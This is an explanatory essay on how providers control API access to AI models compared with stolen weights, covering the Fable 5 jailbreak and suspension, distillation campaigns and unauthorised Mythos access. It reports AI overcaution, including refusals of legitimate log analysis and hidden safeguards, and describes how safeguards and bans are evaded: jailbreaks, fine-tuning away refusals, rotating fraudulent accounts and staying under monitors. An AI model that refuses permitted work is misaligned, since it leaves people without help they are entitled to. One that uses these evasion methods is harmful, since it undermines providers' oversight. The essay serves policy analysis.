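# API access and stolen model weights: cut-offs, query logs and the value of unobserved use

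## Two ways to use another company's model

An outsider can use a company's unpublished AI model by sending requests to the company, or by stealing the model file and running a private copy. The company can restrict or cut off requests, and it normally keeps a record of them, but it can't control or record the use of a copy it doesn't know about. How much that difference matters depends on who the outsider is and what they want to do.

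The file consists of weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and uses to turn a question into an answer. RAND, an American nonprofit research organisation, estimated in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that the weights of a frontier model (one that matches or beats the most capable models of its day) take up terabytes of storage. It cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model is cheap by comparison, at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words). At three words to four tokens, a million words would cost under seven dollars. Those prices are old now, and the per-token figure assumes that the user already has the right machines, but the gap between the two costs is a large part of why anyone would steal a model.

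A provider is a company that runs a model on its own or rented servers and sells the use of it. Its customers have application programming interface (API) access, which means they send requests through a program or a chat application while the weights stay on the provider's servers. A stolen copy is a set of weights that someone took without permission and runs on machines the provider does not control. An open-weight model has weights that its developer has published for anyone to download.

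### One request, two routes

Someone who wants a model's help finding a weak point in a company's network through an API first needs an account. The provider can require a login, vet applicants, give some customers more access than others, and cap the number of queries each may send. Shevlane (2022) described all of these controls in *Structured Access*, when people were mainly thinking of OpenAI's GPT-3. A filter then checks the request, typically using a classifier, a smaller automated system that blocks text it classifies as harmful. If the request gets through, the model may still refuse it, because developers train their models to turn down certain kinds of work. A classifier can also check the answer before the customer sees it. The provider then stores the prompt, the answer, the account details and the connection data in a query log, unless it has agreed with the customer not to.

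These checks sometimes refuse people who have good reasons, but a refusal stops only users who have no alternative. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that an autonomous AI agent system broke into the company's model-sharing platform in July 2026. Hugging Face wanted AI help to analyse the attack, but Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus refused to analyse the logs. James (2026) reported in *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind* that the company turned to a Chinese model, GLM 5.2, instead.

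A provider that monitors how customers use its models can spot those who break the rules and block their accounts. It can also rewrite the rules, remove an ability that turns out to be dangerous, or suspend a model outright, as happened with Fable 5 in June 2026.

With a stolen copy, the same request goes straight to the model, and no account is needed. The provider's classifiers are separate software, and a thief has no reason to run them even if they came with the file. Only the holder can keep a log. The refusals that training built into the model are part of the weights, so the thief gets those too. In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo, whose team wrote the RAND study, said a holder can remove them by fine-tuning, which means training the model further.

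In exchange, the thief has to run the model. That takes computing power, some skill in machine learning, and knowledge of the model's architecture, the structure that the weights fit into. The structure of the weights may itself reveal the architecture. Nevo called these requirements "fairly small potatoes" compared with producing the weights. That seems right for a state with its own data centres, but optimistic for one person with a laptop and a file of several terabytes.

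| | API access | Stolen copy |
|---|---|---|
| Who can stop the use | The provider, at any time | The holder, or someone who finds the machines and shuts them down |
| Who can change the model | The provider; customers can fine-tune it only as far as the provider allows | The holder, who gets no updates from the developer |
| Who sees the prompts | The customer and the provider | The holder, plus anyone who manages to spy on the holder's machines |
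| Who pays for the computing | The provider runs the machines and charges the customer for use | The holder |
| How long the use can last | Until the provider closes the account or retires the model | As long as the holder keeps the file and the machines, with a model that ages |

Several arrangements fall between these columns. An open-weight model legally gives its users nearly everything in the right-hand column, but it gives everybody else the same. An isolated deployment is a licensed copy that a customer, such as a military, runs on its own closed network. The provider can't watch the use but knows who has the weights and on what terms. If someone uses another customer's API credentials, the provider can still log the use and cut it off, but it attributes the use to the victim and sends them the bill. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*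 (Greig, 2026) relays findings from Google's security researchers of fraudulent charges above $100,000 in a single day, and of totals that reached $1 million at some organisations before anyone revoked the access.

### Where the comparison comes from

Before today's models existed, Toby Shevlane, writing at the University of Oxford, described a model as both information and a tool. It is a file that people can inspect, copy and share, and it does useful work when run on a suitable computer. A developer can therefore let others use the tool, within limits, without giving them the file. Shevlane called this structured access.

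The alternative in 2022 was to publish only some of the information, which Shevlane thought worked badly. His example was DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft researchers released without the last piece of code it needed to produce text, because its answers were often offensive. Users could either do nothing with it or find substitute code online and do everything, so the release couldn't allow good uses while preventing bad ones. A developer who has handed over a file also can't take it back if a new danger comes to light, or be sure that the recipient won't share it.

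One objection to structured access is that it gives a few companies a great deal of power. Shevlane accepted this concern and answered that governments could regulate who gets access to what. He added that publishing a model lets each user do as they like with it but doesn't give the public a say over how everyone uses it. This is a fair reply to citizens of the provider's country, but a much weaker one to a foreign government, which has no say over an American company's rules and so has its own reason to want the model weights.

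Shevlane's chapter dates from an earlier period, when OpenAI was approving GPT-3 applications by category of use. He said the whole approach was in its infancy, and he mentioned theft only in passing, as something that good cybersecurity should prevent.

RAND's report two years later was entirely about theft. Its team interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 methods of getting at weights, from guessing passwords to a military takeover of the premises. RAND gave two reasons for concentrating on weights. The first was risk. Weights are the product of everything costly about a model, so a thief skips the computing, the data and the research, and can then abuse the model without restrictions or monitoring. The second was that weights are easier to guard than the alternatives. Terabytes are hard to move out of a building unnoticed, and most people who work with a model never need to read the whole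 file, whereas an engineer can memorize the architecture and leave with it.

The study also sorted attackers into five classes by "operational capacity" (OC). RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the scheme unchanged and applies it to the theft of research techniques.

| Class | Rough size of the operation | Budget, up to | Who belongs here |
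|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2, professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million | Well-known criminal groups, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
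| OC4, standard operations by leading institutions | 100 people, a year | $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000 people, several years | $1 billion | The few operations that the most capable states care about most |

The budgets are only a rough guide to what an attacker can do. A disgruntled employee with access to the weights needs hardly any money, and RAND put insiders in OC3 because defending against them costs about as much as defending against a crime syndicate. At the top of the scale, the budgets probably understate what a state can do, because an agency that has already built its tools and infrastructure pays much less for its next operation than for its first. RAND thought the leading states could each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year.

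RAND's 2024 classes measure an attacker's capacity partly by headcount. According to Hugging Face, an AI system carried out the July 2026 intrusion from start to finish, so headcount may already be a poorer guide to what an attacker can do than it was in 2024.

### The public record on stolen weights

As of early December 2026, no leading developer appears to have publicly confirmed that anyone stole a frontier model's weights and kept them for private use. RAND counted one certain case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing a Meta language model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024. But such leaks put the weights online for anyone to find, and the developer soon hears about them. Covert possession is nearly the opposite, because someone holds a stolen copy and the provider either doesn't know of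 the theft or can't see the copy being used.

The nearest recent case involves Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for other businesses and suffered two break-ins in October 2026. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reported the company's admission that, for a limited set of accounts, the damage extended to "secrets, datasets and incomplete models". 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, described the last item as the unfinished model weights of a few customers. It is not public which customers these were or how good their models were. Greig noted that one affected customer, the software company Notion, had used Fireworks to run open-weight models, and some of the unfinished weights may well have been adaptations of files that anyone can download. According to 杨, the attackers wanted access tokens, which they could resell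 to people looking for cheap use of a model, so they don't seem to have been after weights.

Hugging Face's notice about its break-in lists internal datasets and several credentials among the things the intruder reached, but it, too, mentions no frontier model's weights.

Much of what officials and commentators call theft is distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's answers so that it gains some of the same abilities. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) covered a warning from American agencies that six AI firms based in China had done this on a large scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. An analysis published by Just Security quoted Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, who attributed part of the rapid progress of Chinese models to "theft via distillation". RAND blurs the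 distinction slightly by including distillation in its own list of ways to attack weights. A distiller must send a great many queries through the API, which gives the provider a chance to notice, and ends up with an imitation rather than the original weights.

The lack of a confirmed theft is only weak evidence that none has happened. According to RAND, most intrusions by the best-resourced attackers go on for years before anyone discovers them, and many of the national security experts it consulted said that the great majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo cited the SolarWinds operation, in which hackers that investigators link to Russian intelligence hid a backdoor in a routine software update. They had about 14 months of undetected access and planted malicious software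 in more than 200 organisations, including Microsoft and several US government departments. However, we would also see no confirmed thefts if nobody had yet stolen a frontier model.

The evidence on stolen copies is therefore indirect. It comes from what people do with open-weight models, from thefts of other kinds of data, and from the judgement of security experts, some of whom know of cases they can't discuss.

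## How a provider changes, limits or ends access

A provider's controls range from limiting how fast one customer can send requests to withdrawing a model from everyone. None of them affects a stolen copy, because it runs on other machines, but how much the thief gains by avoiding a control depends on the control.

### From spending caps to retirement

The mildest control is a limit on volume. Anthropic, which sells access to the Claude models, caps how much a customer can spend each month and how many requests and tokens it can send each minute. According to Anthropic's *Rate limits*, a help page for developers, the monthly cap is $500 on the lowest standard tier and $200,000 on the highest, and new customers may start below the lowest tier until they build up a history. The limits take effect automatically and immediately. A customer who reaches the spending cap gets error messages until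 the first of the next month, unless Anthropic agrees to raise the cap.

Honest customers run into these limits too. A separate limit on how quickly usage can grow may block a sudden burst of requests from a company well within its normal allowance. Anthropic also counts usage across a whole organisation, so one badly written program can use up everyone's allowance.

Volume limits hinder misuse mostly at scale. Even the lowest standard tier allows 100,000 tokens of output a minute from Claude Fable 5.2, or about 75,000 words. That is no obstacle to someone who wants a single dangerous answer, but it is more of a nuisance to someone training another model on its outputs. The holder of a stolen copy is limited only by the speed of their own machines, though for a small group that may well be a tighter limit than Anthropic's.

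A new or stricter classifier restricts individual requests rather than customers. Providers usually introduce one after someone discovers that people can get something harmful past the existing filters. Once the new classifier is trained, the provider can apply it to every customer's next request.

Mistaken refusals affect people whose work looks like misuse. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. An Anthropic post divides cybersecurity requests to Fable 5 into four groups. The classifiers are meant to block ransomware and sabotage outright. They are also meant to block penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) and the writing of exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw). Security professionals do both for a living, but Anthropic can't yet reliably tell who is asking. Lower-risk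 work, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, gets through only some of the time. Anthropic wants to allow the fourth group, which includes debugging, log analysis and responding to a break-in. By that standard, the refusals that Hugging Face met after its break-in were probably errors.

The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* quoted Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling, who found that a classifier moved him to a weaker model at the start of nearly every session, including one in which he had typed only "hello!". Biologists generally had trouble with the classifiers. Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that it had expected many false positives (harmless requests that a classifier blocks) and had accepted them because misuse in biology could be catastrophic.

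A provider can also restrict a model without telling its users. Fable 5 launched with safeguards against helping to develop frontier language models, and users couldn't see when these were active. Anthropic estimated that they affected about 0.03% of traffic. It later told Fortune (2026) that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and would make the safeguards visible. Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without such safeguards.

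A ban closes one account. In its *Transparency Hub*, Anthropic (2026) reported banning 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025, for reasons that include breaches of its usage policy, its terms of service and its rules on which regions it serves. Users filed about 52,000 appeals in those months, and Anthropic overturned 1,700 bans, or roughly one for every thirty appeals. That rate is a poor guide to how often Anthropic bans the wrong person, because so few people appealed. Some of those who didn't appeal presumably had something to hide, and some may have opened another account. Anthropic (2026) reported 11.4 million bans for January to June 2026, almost eight times as many, which could mean more abuse or better detection.

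A ban can take effect as soon as the provider imposes it, but the provider has to notice the misuse first. Anthropic's totals don't show how long the banned accounts had been active before the provider noticed. Someone running a stolen copy of the model doesn't need an account, so the provider can't cut them off with a ban.

Identity and country rules shut out whole categories of people, whatever they have done. Unlike a ban, they can apply before any misuse. Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates* (2026) preserves a help page on which Anthropic announced identity checks for "a few use cases" and warned customers that they might have to verify themselves before using certain capabilities. Such rules inevitably exclude honest people who lack the right papers or live in the wrong place. They are also harder to apply to companies than to individuals, because the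 provider knows which company holds the account but often not which employee typed the request. Someone who steals the weights never goes through the provider's checks. The law may forbid the thief to have the model, but a country rule works only because the provider obeys it, and someone who has already broken the law to get the weights is unlikely to obey a licensing rule.

Suspending a model can take just a few hours and cuts off everyone who uses it, nearly all of whom will have done nothing wrong. This happens when the provider or a government sees a danger that it thinks it can't deal with customer by customer.

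Retiring a model also ends access for everyone, but slowly and usually for commercial reasons, since newer models replace old ones and the machines have other uses. Anthropic lists Claude Opus 4.5 as deprecated, meaning that it plans to withdraw the model. A stolen copy keeps working after retirement, but people who built a product or research project around the provider's version have to adapt it to another model.

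### The suspension of Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had heavy safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the company's account of what followed.

Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, found a jailbreak for Fable 5, a way of prompting the model that gets past its safeguards. When prompted this way, Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code demonstrating an exploit for one of them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* describes the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws.

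Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the problem with the White House on Thursday 11 June, and senior officials met about it the next morning. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) reports that they then spent Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued on the phone that a narrow bypass was much less dangerous than one that disabled the safeguards altogether. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026), an official complained that the company hadn't taken the request seriously enough. A source close to Anthropic replied that the first call contained no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes.

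At 5:21pm Eastern time that Friday, 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive. Export controls require a company to get a government licence before sending certain goods or technology to foreigners. According to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic now needed a licence to provide either model to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person" anywhere, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees.

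The order still allowed Americans to use both models, but Anthropic cut them off too because the order applied immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. An address or a payment card shows roughly where a customer is, not their citizenship. Business customers made nationality even harder to check. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig warned clients that a foreign employee's request could reach Fable 5 indirectly, through an internal tool or an automated agent. The firm also told companies to look for software that automatically picked up Anthropic's newest model, since it might have begun using Fable 5 without anyone choosing it.

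Both models were off for everyone by the end of Friday, three days after their release. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept running.

It isn't clear that the government had the power to do this. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identified two legal grounds in the letter. One was a 2018 law that lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation on goods that might end up with the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. However, API customers never receive the weights, and in 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department had advised companies that remote access to software on someone else's servers was not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to extend export controls to such access, which suggests that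 the department did not already have that power. A customer with staff in Canada sued to have the order thrown out.

The US Commerce Department often writes privately to American companies to tell them that they need a licence to deal with a particular buyer, typically for computer chips going to China. But this order covered every foreigner, which Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) called unprecedented for such a letter. If the government's reading of the law stands, a foreign customer's access to any American model depends on the US government as well as on the provider. European officials soon complained about this dependence.

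The government restored access in stages. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that on 26 June Lutnick approved Mythos 5 for more than 100 American companies and government agencies and for their foreign employees. His letter didn't mention Fable 5. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

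An intelligence service that had stolen the weights of Mythos 5 before 12 June could have kept using the model throughout the suspension, while defenders lost access to it. There is no evidence that anyone had stolen them. But the order's stated purpose was to keep the models away from foreign military intelligence, and such services are among the few organisations with a realistic chance of stealing the weights.

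### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

In his letter, Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get hold of the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Bloomberg, which had also seen the letter, reported that he gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary. Most likely, Lutnick named the kind of risk the law requires without describing the evidence for it. Anthropic complained about the same lack of specifics.

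Anonymous officials gave further reasons. One told Axios, in *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. Another, in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), accused Anthropic of releasing the model despite knowing that a jailbreak was possible. A White House official told Cai and Haslett that the administration had consulted the National Security Agency about Amazon's findings and felt it had "proof".

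Anthropic replied that the jailbreak gave an attacker nothing new. It tested other models on the same material and found that several weaker ones, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried on the exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration as Fable 5. Anthropic also said that the government had approved Fable 5's release and that probably no provider can make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks.

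Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the test, and some of the models belong to competitors. The way the dispute ended also supports the company's account. Officials had told Fox Business that the workaround opened up the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. If that was right, it would be odd for the government to settle less than three weeks later for a classifier aimed at one technique, plus promises of earlier access and closer cooperation. The settlement makes more sense if the jailbreak was narrow, or if officials mainly wanted time to secure their own systems.

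It was reasonable to wonder whether there were other ways around Fable 5's safeguards, and this was a better argument for the government than the one about this particular jailbreak. Anthropic, two governments and several outside organisations had spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards before the release, and Amazon's researchers still found a way around them within about two days. Testing the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report can't show whether there are others.

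### The patch

While the models were off, Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. The classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, the user gets a notice and the request goes to Opus 4.8 instead. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong.

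The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, though Anthropic didn't publish how many. This is hard to avoid because the technique consists of asking a model to find and fix mistakes in code, which is also one of the most common things programmers ask for. The 99% figure applies only to the technique that Amazon reported and doesn't measure how well Fable 5 would resist a different one.

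Some customers thought that more than the filter had changed. *Fable's return and fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported complaints within days of the relaunch that the model was performing worse. API customers have trouble checking whether such complaints are right, because the provider can change the model, the filters or the model that answers when a filter is triggered. The provider cannot change a stolen copy, so its holder does not face this uncertainty.

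### Old answers and unnoticed jailbreaks

Cutting off a customer doesn't take back the answers the customer already has. Fable 5 was public for three days before the suspension, and anyone who had used it to find a flaw or write a program still had the result on 13 June. An attacker who needed one piece of working code and already has it loses nothing, but one who relies on the model to guide a break-in step by step has to stop or switch to another model halfway through. The code may become useless later if somebody fixes the flaw it exploits, but that is up to whoever maintains the software under attack, not the AI provider.

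A provider can patch only the problems it has noticed. Anthropic learned of Amazon's technique because Amazon's researchers reported it. A criminal or a spy with a good jailbreak has good reason to keep it secret, and can use it until someone else reports it or the provider spots the pattern in its own records. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of customer data for Fable partly to help it find such jailbreaks. It has also opened a programme for security researchers to submit jailbreaks, and is setting up a team to watch for serious reports around the clock. These measures should shorten the time that a secret jailbreak can be used, but nobody outside the company can say by how much.

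If the holder of a stolen model leaves its weights and other settings alone, a jailbreak that gets past its trained refusals today will have the same chance of success in a year. The model's answer depends on those settings, the weights, the text it receives and some randomness in the choice of each word. An API customer has no such guarantee, because the provider can retrain the model or put a new classifier in front of it. The provider can also ban an account after a run of suspicious attempts, whereas the holder of a copy can fail thousands of times in private without losing access. A thief who has removed the refusals by fine-tuning doesn't need a jailbreak.

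The value of a permanent jailbreak will still fall over time. Anthropic's draft 0-to-4 severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks rates them against the tools attackers already have. Its example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software, disclosed in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell that month, when no other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because the flaw is well known and every scanner detects it. A stolen model loses value in much the same way, as defenders get newer models and fix the flaws the old one can find.

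## How long a cut-off lasts in practice

A ban closes an account, but the person behind it can open another. How effectively a provider can revoke API access therefore depends on how long it takes to find an account and how long the user then takes to replace it.

Suppose an account lasts L days on average and takes R days to replace. The user then has access L/(L + R) of the time. If the provider takes ten days to spot an account and the user replaces it in one, the user has access 10/11 of the time, or 91%, and the bans are little more than a nuisance. If the provider needs two days and the user needs ten, access falls to 2/12, or 17%, which is too little for any work that needs the model every day.

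When accounts are quick to replace, faster detection does little to reduce availability. With R at one day, halving L from ten days to five only brings availability down to 83%. To reach 17% by detection alone, the provider would have to find every account within about five hours. Slowing replacement can do more. With L at ten days, raising R from one day to ten cuts availability to 50%. This favours identity checks, since an honest customer usually goes through them once, while someone who keeps getting banned may need a new identity each time.

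The formula assumes one account at a time. Someone with twenty accounts, each working 17% of the time and banned independently, has at least one working account 97% of the time. They lose capacity, because on average only three or four of the twenty work at once. But the bans may not be independent. If the accounts share a payment card or send requests at the same times, a provider that notices the link can close all twenty together.

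Anthropic's ban totals give neither L nor R, so the evidence has to come from particular cases.

### Anthropic's count of fraudulent accounts

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published in February 2026, reports that three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, still held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and used the answers to train their own models.

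In a later and larger case, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of holding more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. It made the accusation in a letter to two US senators on 10 June, according to Freifeld (2026) in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. The operators concentrated on software engineering and agentic reasoning (working through a task in many steps), according to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*.

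| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading other answers, inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, tool use, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Software engineering, agentic reasoning |

The Alibaba figures average about 640,000 exchanges a day, but only 26 per account if every account was open throughout, which a busy programmer might send. The accounts probably weren't all open for the whole period, so those open on a given day would have averaged more, but the figure still suggests why limits on each customer's volume don't stop such a campaign.

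Much of the traffic came through commercial resellers. Anthropic found one network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixing the developers' requests with those of unrelated customers. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

Anthropic noticed the campaigns because their requests were repetitive. A single request to analyse some data looks innocent, but Anthropic was seeing tens of thousands of variations on the same request from hundreds of coordinated accounts. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and timing, and Anthropic traced some of them to individual researchers. So a provider can link accounts, at least when their users are careless.

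Anthropic has been less successful at keeping people out. By February it had built new detection tools and tightened its checks on the kinds of account that fraudsters used most. The Alibaba campaign began two months later and was the largest Anthropic had seen, though it may look so large partly because detection had improved. Even if it was Anthropic that ended the campaign on 5 June, the operators had already had more than six weeks of access.

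### Transfer stations

Chinese developers call these resellers "transfer stations". ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, found them offering Anthropic's models for as little as 10% of the official price. It argued that Anthropic had misread the market by treating the resellers as something a few AI labs had set up to extract American models. The labs are a small part of the trade, and the resellers advertise openly on shopping sites and messaging apps. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, attributes the trade to the rising price of frontier models and to regional restrictions. Most customers are therefore probably ordinary programmers who can't get Claude or can't afford it.

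MITRE, a nonprofit that catalogues methods of attack, notes in *AI Service Proxies* that malicious requests are difficult to pick out of such a mixture. Reselling also changes R, because the reseller replaces a banned account for the customer, who may not even notice.

Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90% off* reports that resellers use stolen credentials, substitute other models for Claude, and record their customers' prompts and answers to sell as training data. A developer hoping to learn from Claude may therefore be paying to learn from a much weaker model, and a customer who sends confidential information is trusting an anonymous reseller with it.

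A developer can also get around bans by buying resold conversations that other people had with Claude. The developer needs no account, so the provider has none to close. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers this much harder to stop than direct querying.

### The September advisory

The most detailed official account is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, which the NSA, CISA and FBI released on 8 September 2026. The three American security agencies accuse six companies of extracting billions of tokens over millions of requests since at least late 2024. The six are the four that Anthropic had named, plus StepFun and Z.AI.

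According to the agencies, the companies spread their requests over several routes, including the providers' own APIs, cloud companies and transfer stations. When a provider blocks one route, software automatically switches to another. For a company with such a system, R is close to zero unless all the routes close at once. No American lab can close them all alone, so the agencies want AI companies, cloud companies and resellers of access to compare what they see. Anthropic already shares some technical indicators. But SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that competing labs have no established way to share information on this scale, and that the agencies didn't suggest who should organise it.

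The agencies also recommend quietly giving suspected distillers worse answers. A distiller who is banned knows to move to another account, but one who gets slightly worse answers may stay and keep collecting bad training data, so keeping the account does them little good. The agencies' own findings suggest this has limits, because distillers test the quality of the answers they receive to catch such tricks. SecureWorld adds that honest customers with heavy workloads may now wonder whether they are getting worse answers too. Anthropic backed down after facing a similar objection to hiding some of Fable 5's safeguards from users.

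The advisory's general picture is more reliable than its details. That picture matches Anthropic's, although the agencies drew partly on what companies had already disclosed, so the two accounts aren't fully independent. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. But R1 came out in January 2025, and neither American model was public until August 2025 or later. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but the dates still don't fit, because the period they give ends in mid-2025.

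The agencies also call distillation the "critical core" of how the six companies develop models. Anthropic attributed 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, which seems a small number for a method that central, though Anthropic could count only what it detected, and only on Claude. The agencies think the Chinese government likely knew about the distillation, but SecureWorld notes that they inferred this and presented no direct evidence of state direction.

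China's foreign ministry rejected the accusations the next day. Spokeswoman Mao Ning asked the United States to stop "smearing China" and credited China's AI progress to self-reliance and open cooperation, according to China Daily's *China slams US allegations on AI distillation* (2026). When the White House made a similar accusation in April, the Chinese embassy called it "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. Stan (2026) observed in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* that the ministry hadn't disputed any of the specific allegations, and that none of the companies was publicly known to have done so by 10 September. Alibaba hadn't immediately answered Reuters in June either. I wouldn't read much into the silence, because even an innocent company might see nothing to gain from arguing with the NSA.

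### Two weeks with Mythos Preview

Grey-market resellers thrive because anyone can open an ordinary account. Access to Claude Mythos Preview should have been much easier to guard, because Anthropic offered it to only about fifty organisations, through Project Glasswing. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 and restricted access because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

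A handful of people from a private online forum gained access to Anthropic's Mythos model on the same day. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) first reported this on 21 April. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the others got in through that person's access. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that they proved it to Bloomberg with screenshots and a live demonstration. Quiroz-Gutierrez's *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (2026) reports that they had used the model continuously and still had access when the story came out.

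Anthropic replied that it was investigating "a report" of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems, and that it had no evidence that anything beyond those systems was affected. The wording suggests the company learned of the intrusion from journalists. It may have known earlier and been watching quietly, but it would then be odd that the group could still give a demonstration.

A log protects a model only if someone reads it, or if software picks out the entries that someone should read. Any records of those two weeks would have held many requests from unauthorized users, but the requests looked harmless. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), the group avoided offensive hacking, reportedly to escape detection. A classifier that looks for dangerous content would therefore have found nothing, and catching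 the group would have required someone to check who was sending the requests.

It is unclear exactly when or how the access ended, and Anthropic doesn't appear to have said publicly. AI Pulse's *US government suspects China-linked group accessed powerful AI model* (2026), a brief summary of an article in The Verge, says the group had access for two weeks "before being cut off". If that is right, the cut-off came at about the time of Bloomberg's story, and publicity may well have prompted it, but this is weak evidence. Bloomberg's source also claimed that the group could reach other unreleased Anthropic models, and closing one route might not have stopped that.

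For a restricted model, L can evidently be long. R should be long too, since the group would need another insider and can't simply buy a new account. R depends on how many insiders there are. David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. He also guessed that if a random forum could get in, China already had. Some officials seem to have had the same worry. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites one unnamed person who said that the June restrictions were partly due to suspicions that a China-linked group had used Mythos.

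### What distillation leaves behind

The forum group never had the weights, so when their access ended they had only the answers they had saved. A distiller uses saved answers to train another model, which is more useful than the answers themselves.

The developer sends the stronger model many prompts in the areas where its own model is weak, then trains its own model to produce answers like the ones it gets back. DeepSeek also asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer, which gave its own model a method to copy as well as a result. The stronger model can also grade the weaker model's attempts at a task, and training then reinforces whatever scored well.

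A ban doesn't undo what a distiller has already gained, because the improvement is in the distiller's own weights. Interruptions also do little harm to distillation. At 17% availability, collecting a given set of answers through one account takes about six times as long as with continuous access. That delay is inconvenient, but an interruption halfway through a break-in might make a hacker's attempt fail.

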